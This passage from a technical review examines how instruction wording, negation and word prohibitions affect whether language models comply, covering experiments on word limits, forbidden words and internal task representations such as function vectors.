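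The effect went the other way for JSON, but nearly all of the reversal comes from GPT-4o mini, which improved from 7.0% to 55.0%. Without it, the average is 14.3% for the positive wording and 13.7% for the "avoid" wording. Scores were low in large part because models often put JSON inside a Markdown code block, which marks text as code, and the program rejected such output even when the JSON was valid. GPT-4o mini may therefore have improved only because one wording discouraged code blocks. The experiment is weak evidence about how wording affects structural constraints in general.

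### Whether scoring creates the effect

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's measured performance when its prompt is paraphrased, and some researchers doubt that it is a property of the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from scoring rules that mark down correct answers in an unexpected form. Under one such rule, "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". If one prompt leads the model to write the number in words and another leads it to use digits, its score will change even though its answer is the same.

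Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual scoring rule compared the probabilities of the answer options. Under this rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each written answer matched the reference. This change also raised the average correlation between templates in how they ranked the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

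On mathematics problems, a scoring program with good rules worked as well as a judge. It recognised equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). Hua and colleagues also had three students mark a sample of answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the twelve templates. The result for the other 27% depended on the template, so some of the sensitivity was real.

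This argument hardly affects the word counts in WISE, because a nine-word answer breaks an eight-word limit whatever its format. The program could still be too strict by counting additions such as "Here is the answer", but such openings appeared in fewer than 0.4% of the outputs under every wording. The argument does apply to the JSON test, where the program rejected usable answers because they were in code blocks.

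Zhou and colleagues partly addressed such cases in IFEval by adding a second, looser score, which accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line. Under this score, the share of prompts for which GPT-4 followed every instruction rose from 76.9% to 79.3%. But removing a line can also make an answer of the wrong length pass, so the looser score is less suitable for word limits.

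Hua and colleagues used templates that changed how a prompt introduced a question or labelled its options, and they scored whether the answer was right. None of their benchmarks tested constraints on the output. A model could name the largest planet correctly under every template and still break a five-word limit under some wordings.

Replacing a rule with a judge may also shift the sensitivity to the wording of the judge's prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this point and argues that researchers should measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on that wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led to different preferred answers in 5 of 20 cases. That sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. For a word limit, a program that counts words avoids the problem.

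### Ordinary paraphrases

The wordings in WISE are deliberately varied, and some are awkward. To test how models handle more ordinary variation, Dong and colleagues expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten. Three of the new prompts reword the original, three add a constraint that doesn't interfere with it, and three change the constraint's value or the task. A model passes a group only if it passes every prompt. The table gives the results for three of the 46 models, with separate scores for the original and each set of three.

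| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 added constraints | With 3 changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The drop to the last column overstates the effect of wording, since six of the nine added prompts change more than the wording. A score that requires ten passes would also drop without any wording effect. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore also ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten repetitions for 85.6% of the prompts, but passed all ten related prompts for only 71.0%. Random variation doesn't explain this difference, but much of it probably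 comes from the added and changed constraints.

Rewording alone lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B by only 3 to 6 points, even though failing one prompt in four was enough to fail the whole group. This drop is much smaller than in WISE. One reason may be that ordinary paraphrases often leave the constraint nearly intact. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a post "with at least 400 words" became one that "should be at least 400 words long". Another reason is that many IFEval constraints, such as adding a title, are easier to meet than an exact length.

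A language model wrote these paraphrases, and another checked them. Such checks can miss changes of meaning, which is a risk for any study that relies on them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used a similar procedure to reword commands for simulated robots. A team member then reviewed 240 paraphrases that a language model had accepted and judged that 32% of them changed the task. The wording effects remained when the team analyzed only the paraphrases judged equivalent.

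Their experiment also shows how large the effect can be when a model has trained on a single wording. OpenVLA turns camera images and written commands into robot movements, and its developers had tuned it on one fixed sentence per task. On one set of tasks, it succeeded 85.6% of the time with those sentences and 47.6% with paraphrases. Training on more wordings is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has learned an abstract encoding.

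### Encoding, control or counting

If a model complies with the "exactly" wording but not with "Avoid using", it may encode the requirement differently in the two cases, or the encoding may control the output to a different degree. The model may also count less accurately after a harder sentence.

Some evidence supports the counting explanation. In WISE, models succeeded only half of the time even with the positive wording, so many of them were working near the limit of their ability to count as they wrote. Any further difficulty could have made them fail. Zhan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so it could not draft an answer and check its length. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more reliable across related prompts, although it made Qwen3-32B worse. The runs date from June 2026, and some of the companies have since released newer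 models. Those models may count better, particularly when they reason first, which could shrink the effect of wording.

The smaller loss with the 8-to-12-word range also fits the counting explanation, because miscounting by one word is less likely to violate a range. But it fits a loose encoding equally well, because a model that had encoded only "about ten words" would usually pass the range test and often fail the exact one.

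Other results are harder to attribute to counting. Including a keyword once requires almost no counting, yet the "avoid" wording lowered the number of compliant answers by a third of the total. When models missed the five-word target, their answers were typically about 1.5 words off under the "Do not use" and "Never" wordings, much as they were under the positive wording, so these failures could be ordinary miscounts. Under "Avoid using", they were typically 4.2 words off, and a model that was trying to write five words would seldom miscount by that much.

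Wording can also matter when the answer is a single digit. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models to rate their agreement with 239 political statements from 1 to 7. They changed the sentence structure, for example from "organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate" to a sentence beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that". In Gemma-3-4B, such changes typically shifted the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while repeating the same prompt shifted it by 0.2 to 0.4. The shifts were smaller in the larger models. Part of the effect may be legitimate, since "It is the vaccination certificate that" suggests a contrast with other documents. Even so, the result makes it less likely that wording matters only because it affects counting.

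That leaves encoding and control, which outputs alone can't separate. The missing keywords suggest that the models encoded the instruction as a ban on the word. But a model could also have encoded the requirement correctly and still left the word out because of a learned tendency to omit any word after "avoid". The same doubt applies to "Use no word count except", where 9.3% of the answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5% under the positive wording. The models may not have encoded a target length, or their tendency to answer simple questions briefly may have overridden it.

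Dong and colleagues provide a little evidence from a probe trained to predict whether two small Qwen models would comply, using their internal state at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model followed and one that it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some failures are therefore predictable before the model starts writing, so not all of them can be accidents of counting. But the probe may only be detecting which types of constraint are difficult.

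They also tested whether models comply more often with prompts they find more predictable, as would be expected if compliance depended mainly on familiar strings. A prompt's predictability indicated compliance no better than chance (50% and 53%). This is only weak evidence against the surface-pattern explanation, because most of a prompt describes the task, and the few words of the constraint barely affect the prompt's average predictability.

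Equal compliance across wordings would also be ambiguous. When Li and colleagues gave their robots the command for a different task in the same scene, some robots still carried out the usual task successfully. Those robots also coped well with paraphrases, because they hardly needed the command. Similarly, a model that tends to write eight-word answers would comply with every wording of an eight-word limit without encoding any of them. Only a sensitivity test, which changes the requirement itself, could rule this out.

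## Prohibitions and the words they name

The instruction "Do not mention Paris" has to contain the word it forbids. A word in the prompt tends to become more likely in the output, but the meaning of this instruction requires "Paris" to become less likely. Adding the instruction would therefore make a model write "Paris" more often if it relied on the word alone, and less often if it encoded the requirement. The negatively worded count instructions that Zhan and colleagues tested don't create this conflict, because "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" names the number of words the answer should have.

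In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how the mere presence of a word in the prompt affects GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They put a sentence or a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question. Every model then gave that word a higher probability as the answer, as much as 10 to 100 times higher, although it usually remained improbable. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, doesn't require the word to be relevant, so a prohibition that names a word should trigger it too.

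### Negated sentences and suppressed thoughts

Psycholinguistic research suggests that people understand "not" by first retrieving the meaning it negates and then using that meaning to work out what to exclude, according to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). A reader of "The door is not open" would briefly consider an open door. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites neuroscientists who argue that people also represent the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not open" becomes something like "closed".

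In the better-known white bear finding, from social psychology, Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that trying not to think about a white bear can bring it to mind more. As Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) explain in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, the usual account of this effect, called ironic rebound, is that people have to check whether they are complying, and each check revives the thought, especially when they are occupied with something else. The human effect is therefore a failure of control rather than encoding, since someone can understand the instruction perfectly and still fail to follow it.

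### Pressure towards the forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured a model's tendency to produce a particular word and how much forbidding the word reduces that tendency. The experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". The model answered each prompt with and without the sentence "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", with the forbidden word changed to match the prompt.

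Rana defines pressure, *P*₀, as the probability that the answer begins with the forbidden word when there is no ban. It adds up the different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but leaves out longer words such as "Parisian". With *P*₁ as the same probability under the ban, suppression is

$$\Delta P = P_0 - P_1$$

Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban and fitted a curve to the share that broke it:

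$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

The curve rises from about 5% when the model would never have used the word to 45% when it would always have used it, though individual prompts varied widely around the curve. Even where the pressure was at least 0.8, the model obeyed the ban in 56% of its answers, so the meaning of the instruction usually had an effect.

The task makes a prohibition harder to obey than it would be in most conversations. No other single word correctly names the capital of France, so a model that answers "Paris" may be following the instruction to answer the question. Some violations could result from a conflict between two instructions that the model has encoded equally well.

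Rana then compared the 624 prompts for which the model's most probable answer broke the ban (failures) with the 1,876 for which it didn't (successes). To find where the two groups diverged, Rana used the logit lens, which converts the internal state after any layer into word probabilities. Up to layer 21 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0, the forbidden word had almost no probability in either group. Among high-pressure prompts without the ban, its probability then rose to 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes. With the ban, it ended at 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes.

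Each attention and feed-forward update adds to or subtracts from the word's final score, so Rana could divide the score among them. Under the ban, the last layer's feed-forward update added 12.4 points in the high-pressure failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. Most of the difference in this layer therefore comes from the feed-forward update, which continued to raise the score of the usual answer.

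To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, replacing the state at the final position with the one from the run without the ban. After the last layer, that state alone determines the next word, so replacing it necessarily reproduces the result without the ban. Patching is more informative at layers 20 to 25, where it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. In these failures, the ban had apparently changed the states in a way that made the forbidden word more likely. But Rana chose the prompts evenly across levels of pressure, which gave extra weight to failures at low pressure, where this happens most.

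Attention to the forbidden word does not seem to explain the failures. The model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes.

### Priming failures and weak suppression

Rana grouped the failures by how the ban affected the forbidden word's probability. Grouping the successes the same way shows how common each effect is when the model obeys.

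| Effect of the ban on the forbidden word | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised its probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.1 | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |

In the largest group of failures, the model suppressed the prohibited word, but too weakly. Exposure to the word alone should have made it more probable, but it became less probable, so the model must have encoded at least part of the prohibition. These are mainly failures of control, though an imprecise encoding could also contribute. For example, the model might have encoded "Paris" as undesirable but not as ruled out by the instruction.

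The first group contains the priming failures, in which naming the forbidden word made it more likely. This is priming by a word, unlike the structural priming in the earlier experiments. Rana's comparison can't establish that the model encoded "Paris" and missed "Do not", though the result looks that way. The prompt without the ban never mentions the forbidden word, so the measured change combines the effect of seeing the word with the effect of forbidding it. A third prompt that mentions the word neutrally, such as "The word 'Paris' has five letters", could separate the two effects. The probabilities below are invented.

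| | Word absent | Neutral mention | Ban | Change Rana would measure | Change due to the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming failure | 5% | 75% | 55% | +50 points | −20 points |
| Weak suppression | 90% | 95% | 70% | −20 points | −25 points |

In this example, the prohibition works about equally well in both cases, and only the effect of exposure differs. In a priming failure, the model may therefore have encoded the prohibition correctly, but exposure outweighed it. The model may also not have encoded the prohibition at all, in which case the ban would have the same effect as the neutral mention. Failures with little change are just as ambiguous, because two opposite effects could have cancelled out.

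Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of the word, as in "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test this. The change could help only where exposure to the word is the problem.

### Two white-bear experiments

Mann and colleagues looked for ironic rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts named a topic, forbade a word and continued with distracting text. One prompt contained a request to write about farm animals, then "Do not mention sheep", then a sentence about raising cows and pigs for food. The distracting text was up to 1,024 tokens long and was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of the surrounding text. The team then measured the surprisal of the forbidden word.

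Mann and colleagues found rebound immediately after the instruction in most models, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. Related text produced the most rebound and repetition the least. They also switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely, and the strongest amplifying heads were in the middle layers.

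The measurement that Mann and colleagues call "rebound" shows less than the name suggests. They compared each prompt with those that had the longest distractors, assuming that the instruction had lost its influence by then. A positive value therefore shows only that the word was more probable soon after the instruction than long after it, and contextual entrainment could produce that if it fades with distance. They conclude that longer distractors intensify rebound, but in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors. In people, distraction is supposed to make suppression harder. Related text is also a poor test of distraction, because a sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely with or without a ban.

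In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with one of four additions. The requests covered 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. They checked whether each whole output named the concept and scored how similar the output was in meaning to the concept.

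| Addition to the request | Outputs that named the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| The same ban, with a description in place of the name | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

In matched comparisons, outputs under the direct ban were 0.012 closer to the concept than outputs from prompts with nothing added. This effect is small (*d* = 0.23, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret it as leakage, in which a model told to avoid knives, for example, still writes about chopping.

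Exposure to the name can't fully explain the shift, because the ban that only described the concept produced nearly the same shift. The description could still have made related words more likely. The ban on flowers is harder to explain by leakage. It mentions nothing related to bears, yet it left the outputs closer to the concept than the direct ban did, by 0.0115 in matched comparisons, so forbidding the bear may even have reduced the shift. If any prohibition moves a description of the Arctic towards white bears, the shift under the direct ban isn't evidence of rebound.

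This control isn't a fair comparison either, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept from their analyses of the two relevant bans but kept such outputs in the other conditions, where they presumably raised the average similarity. The exclusion also casts doubt on the zeros. The analysis of the direct ban includes 375 outputs instead of 408. If the missing 33 all named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% without any ban.

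Probes detected the concept in the model's internal states much more strongly when the prompt banned it than when the prompt didn't mention it. A model has to represent the white bear to encode "Do not mention white bear" correctly, so this result doesn't show that the ban failed. In a true counterpart of ironic rebound, probes would detect the concept more strongly under the ban than under the instruction to include it, and Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they found no consistent sign of this.

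A cleaner comparison uses instructions that name the word in both conditions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) had Claude models write a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word or not thinking about it. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Exposure to the word was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rest of the instruction.

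### Forbidding words in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using any of the forbidden words on a card. The game resembles ordinary use of a prohibition more closely than Rana's prompts do, because a player can always find another way to describe the word. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways of forbidding words in Gemma-3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model. A response complied if it contained neither a forbidden word nor a word with the same root, and didn't give away the word to be guessed.

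| Method | Does the prompt name the forbidden words? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | No | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | Yes | 91.2% |
| Blocking forbidden tokens in advance | No | 98.5% |
| Blocking forbidden words as they appear | No | 96.4% |
| Changing internal states | No | 55.7% |

Although the instruction named every forbidden word, the share of descriptions containing one fell from 52.1% to 2.6%. The prohibition far outweighed any effect of exposure to the words. Blocking tokens worked slightly better, but it provides no evidence about encoding because it makes the words impossible to produce regardless of the model's internal states.

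For the last method, Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature most active on each forbidden word, then pushed the model's states away from those features as it wrote. This worked much worse than a plain instruction. The feature that responds most to a word may not be one that makes the model write it, so a failed intervention of this kind doesn't show that the concept was absent. Even 55.7% may be too high, because about 45% of these descriptions in the sample that people read switched to another language, where an Italian word is unlikely to appear.

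People guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions written under the instruction and 38% of those written with tokens blocked, though each figure is based on only about 60 descriptions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model too cautious. If so, the model avoided more than the listed words, which is the opposite of leakage.

In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance with the same kind of instruction rose from 72.2% without reasoning to 97.4% with it. But the team penalized repeated tokens only when reasoning was on, and if that penalty covered the prompt, it directly discouraged the forbidden words. The increase therefore may not show that the model encoded the list either way and needed reasoning to apply it.

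### Whether the negation is encoded

Negated questions help test whether seeing the wrong answer in the prompt causes failures, because the prompt need not contain it. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. "Madrid" doesn't occur in the question, so exposure to the word can't be the cause. As in Rana's experiment, models failed more often when they had been more confident of the original answer. A model might also reasonably mistake such an odd question for a slip by the user.

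In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had handled the negation correctly. This is good evidence that the state carries the negation and affects the output. The same changes occurred in the failures but were weaker. In one attention head that helps retrieve the original answer, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successes, and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on selected neurons, the model stopped repeating its original answer in 41% of the failures.

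Zhou and colleagues reached a similar result with unfinished sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open models preferred the right word in only 45% to 58% of cases, yet "not" moved their preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Weakening the usual association could produce that shift by itself, but in more than 80% of the examples, attention in the middle layers also promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Restricting attention in the later layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. The gain is probably somewhat inflated because the team chose the best layer for each model using the same examples it tested on, but it supports the view that later processing was overriding a usable encoding.

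Some models behave as though the negation were missing. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a group of open models agreed 29% of the time that someone should carry out an ethically doubtful action. They rejected the claim that the person should *not* do it 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 71% expected if they had ignored "not". Commercial models made this error far less often. The experiment examined only answers, so it can't rule out that the models encoded the negation but didn't use it, though it gives no reason to think this happened.

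When a model uses a word it was told not to use, the evidence suggests that it encoded the prohibition but something else outweighed it, at least in the weak-suppression failures. It is unclear whether this also holds for the priming failures, which still need to be compared with a neutral mention of the same word. The evidence also doesn't show that the encoding is abstract, since a model could respond correctly to "not" and still treat "Do not mention Paris" and "Leave Paris out" as different requirements. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it is abstract, because accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not".

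## How instructions are encoded inside the model

To test whether a model encodes two wordings of an instruction the same way, researchers have to find the internal state that represents the instruction and compare it across wordings. They first developed their main methods on tasks shown through examples, and most of the evidence still comes from tasks with one-word answers, such as naming an antonym.

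### Extracting a function vector

Given a prompt such as "old: new, awake: asleep, hot:", a capable model continues with "cold", even though the prompt doesn't name the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task here.

They first ran the model on many prompts that it completed correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token. For head *j* and a set of prompts *P* that show task *t*, the average is

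$$\bar a_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p)$$

Averaging removes what varies between the prompts, such as the individual words, and keeps what they share. Todd and colleagues then shuffled the answers, as in "old: asleep, awake: new, hot:", so that the examples no longer showed a task. While the model read this uninformative prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer *y* rose:

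$$\text{effect}_j = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If the probability of "cold" rises from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. A head's final score is its average over all prompts and tasks. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best-scoring heads, *A*:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

To test the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. If the vector carries the antonym task, a model given only "clean:" should answer "dirty". In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the vector came from 10 of the 448 heads. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries the model could answer after ten proper examples.

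| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in text very different from the prompts it came from. When GPT-J had to complete "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of *x*, it gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. This shows that the vector's effect is portable. Invariance would also require the model to compute the same vector itself from differently worded prompts.

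### From examples to instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) replaced the examples with instructions like "Map a country to its capital city". A large Llama model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the team used the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the uninformative prompts were random tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

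Across 50 datasets, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on instruction-free queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. But three base models did nearly as well as the tuned ones when given vectors from their tuned versions. These base models could apparently use a task state that they were poor at producing from an instruction.

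Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 best-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 best for examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones, so most of the heads differed. The overlap is probably not due to chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger change to the model's activations.

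These results suggest that function vectors are not a common representation of the task. They are much weaker evidence that no common representation exists, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove. A model has to infer a task from examples but can read it directly from an instruction, so different heads may be involved even if they lead to the same state. The cut-off at 20 heads adds to the uncertainty because the instruction heads had much lower scores than the example heads. This suggests that more heads contribute to representing instructions, and a ranking of many weak contributors is less reliable.

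The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because examples and an instruction differ far more than two wordings of one instruction do. In the heads that both methods selected, short and long instructions produced more similar outputs than instructions and examples did. But the procedure averages over five instructions, so it doesn't show whether each would produce the same vector alone.

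### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, searched for attention heads that the model uses for both kinds of prompt. They used the logit lens to convert each head's output into words, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After "The capital city of Japan is", one head's output corresponded to "cities" and "towns". It gave much the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". That prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head wasn't simply copying. When the task was to name a product's maker, the head's output corresponded to "companies" instead.

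Instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of such heads across 17 simple tasks. The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Patching gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt and inserted the averages, at different strengths, into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Averages from five instruction wordings and from examples had similar effects, but averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not.

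This comes close to a test of abstract encoding, because the same heads carried an interchangeable signal for several wordings of a task and a different signal for a different task. But the heads recovered only 10% of performance on some tasks and up to 90% on others, so for some tasks most of the encoding must be outside these heads. Also, many of the instructions were sentences to complete, like the one about Japan, rather than requests.

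The result suggests that wording may affect accuracy because different wordings produce the same encoding at different strengths. The model's accuracy on antonyms varied up to fourfold between prompts, and the heads were more active on prompts that it answered correctly. Inserting an amplified average from successful prompts repaired some of the failures. The repair doesn't prove that explanation, though, because the inserted average could also supply information that the failed prompt never produced.

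### When invariance and causal effect separate

One part of a model may stay the same across wordings while another affects behaviour. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found this for seven concepts, including antonyms and cause and effect. They presented each concept through examples in English, examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. By this measure, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, largely regardless of the concept.

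The perpendicular vectors may still have had something in common. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part with length 3 and a concept part with length 1, and that any two different parts are perpendicular. Two vectors with the same format but different concepts then have a similarity of 9/10. Two with the same concept but different formats have a similarity of only 1/10, even though their concept parts are identical.

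Opiełka and colleagues also built concept vectors. For each attention head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a concept. In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors.

They then added both kinds of vector while Llama 3.1 70B processed a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without a vector, the model favoured the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability.

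| Antonym vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| French examples | "su", which begins the French "sucré" (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the concept, while the concept vector had the same effect whatever its source. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors taken from a matching format. They also did almost nothing when the prompt contained only a query, so they could strengthen a task already in the prompt but couldn't introduce one.

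*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on concept vectors, found that using more varied prompts didn't help patching find the abstract heads. Both papers used examples rather than instructions, but their results suggest that in research on instructions, too, a state found by its causal effect may be tied to the format, and a state found by its invariance may have little influence on the output.

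### The state at the end of an instruction

Function vectors come from the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined the model's states earlier in the prompt, at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, and called them instruction vectors. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, after tuning on example responses, and after further tuning on preferences.

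Four of the eight tasks formed contrastive pairs, in which the query stays the same and only the instruction changes. In one pair, the model had to give an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. In the other, it had to give an animal's typical colour or say whether the animal can fly. The other four tasks came from an existing benchmark and included recognising sarcasm and counting objects.

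The team ran the model on the full prompt and copied the state at the end of the instruction. They then gave the model the query after a meaningless filler token and replaced the filler's state with the copied one. They measured how much this changed the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the most probable next token, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth.

Patching two layers at once sometimes had more effect than the two layers' separate effects added together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity:

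$$E(i \text{ and } j) \geq E(i) + E(j)$$

If this holds, testing one layer at a time underestimates how much the state matters, but the detailed results for the 1-billion-parameter models are mixed.

| Model and task | Layers | Gain from each layer alone | Sum | Gain from both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, whether an animal can fly | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 each | at most 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Base, an animal's colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
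| After preference tuning, antonyms | 0 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds significantly for every model and task, but their significance test seems to contain an error. The test scores each of 100 samples as 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't. The published statistics match what you would get by comparing the average score with 50 instead of 0.5, which would make any result look significant. Superadditivity therefore appears in some cases but is doubtful as a general rule.

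The gains are also modest. In the tuned 1-billion-parameter models, patching raised the reciprocal rank by at most 0.01 on any of the four benchmark tasks. The state at the end of an instruction contains some information about the task, but a patched model is often far from performing the task.

### Whether the state selects a processing route

To find out how the models use these states, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from each token to the output in the 1-billion-parameter models. They replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for that input. They then followed each attention head to the position it attended to most, and kept the paths that on their own would put the right answer among the 100 most probable tokens.

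More such paths usually started at the end of the instruction than anywhere else. The exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." Most of its paths started at the first full stop, where the question is already complete. The paths for different tasks used nearly the same heads in the first layers but different heads in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the instruction vector selects the route the model uses to process the query.

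The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the tracing involves no intervention. Naming a colour may need different heads from answering "yes" or "no", regardless of what signals the task. A direct test would swap the instruction vectors of two tasks while keeping the query fixed, and check whether the later heads changed accordingly.

The team also argues that base models form these states but need instruction tuning to use them to select routes. Their patching results make this less clear, because the base model could evidently use the state too. Patching raised the reciprocal rank on the flying task by as much as 0.17 in the base model, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 in the two tuned versions.

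### Early or just-in-time encoding

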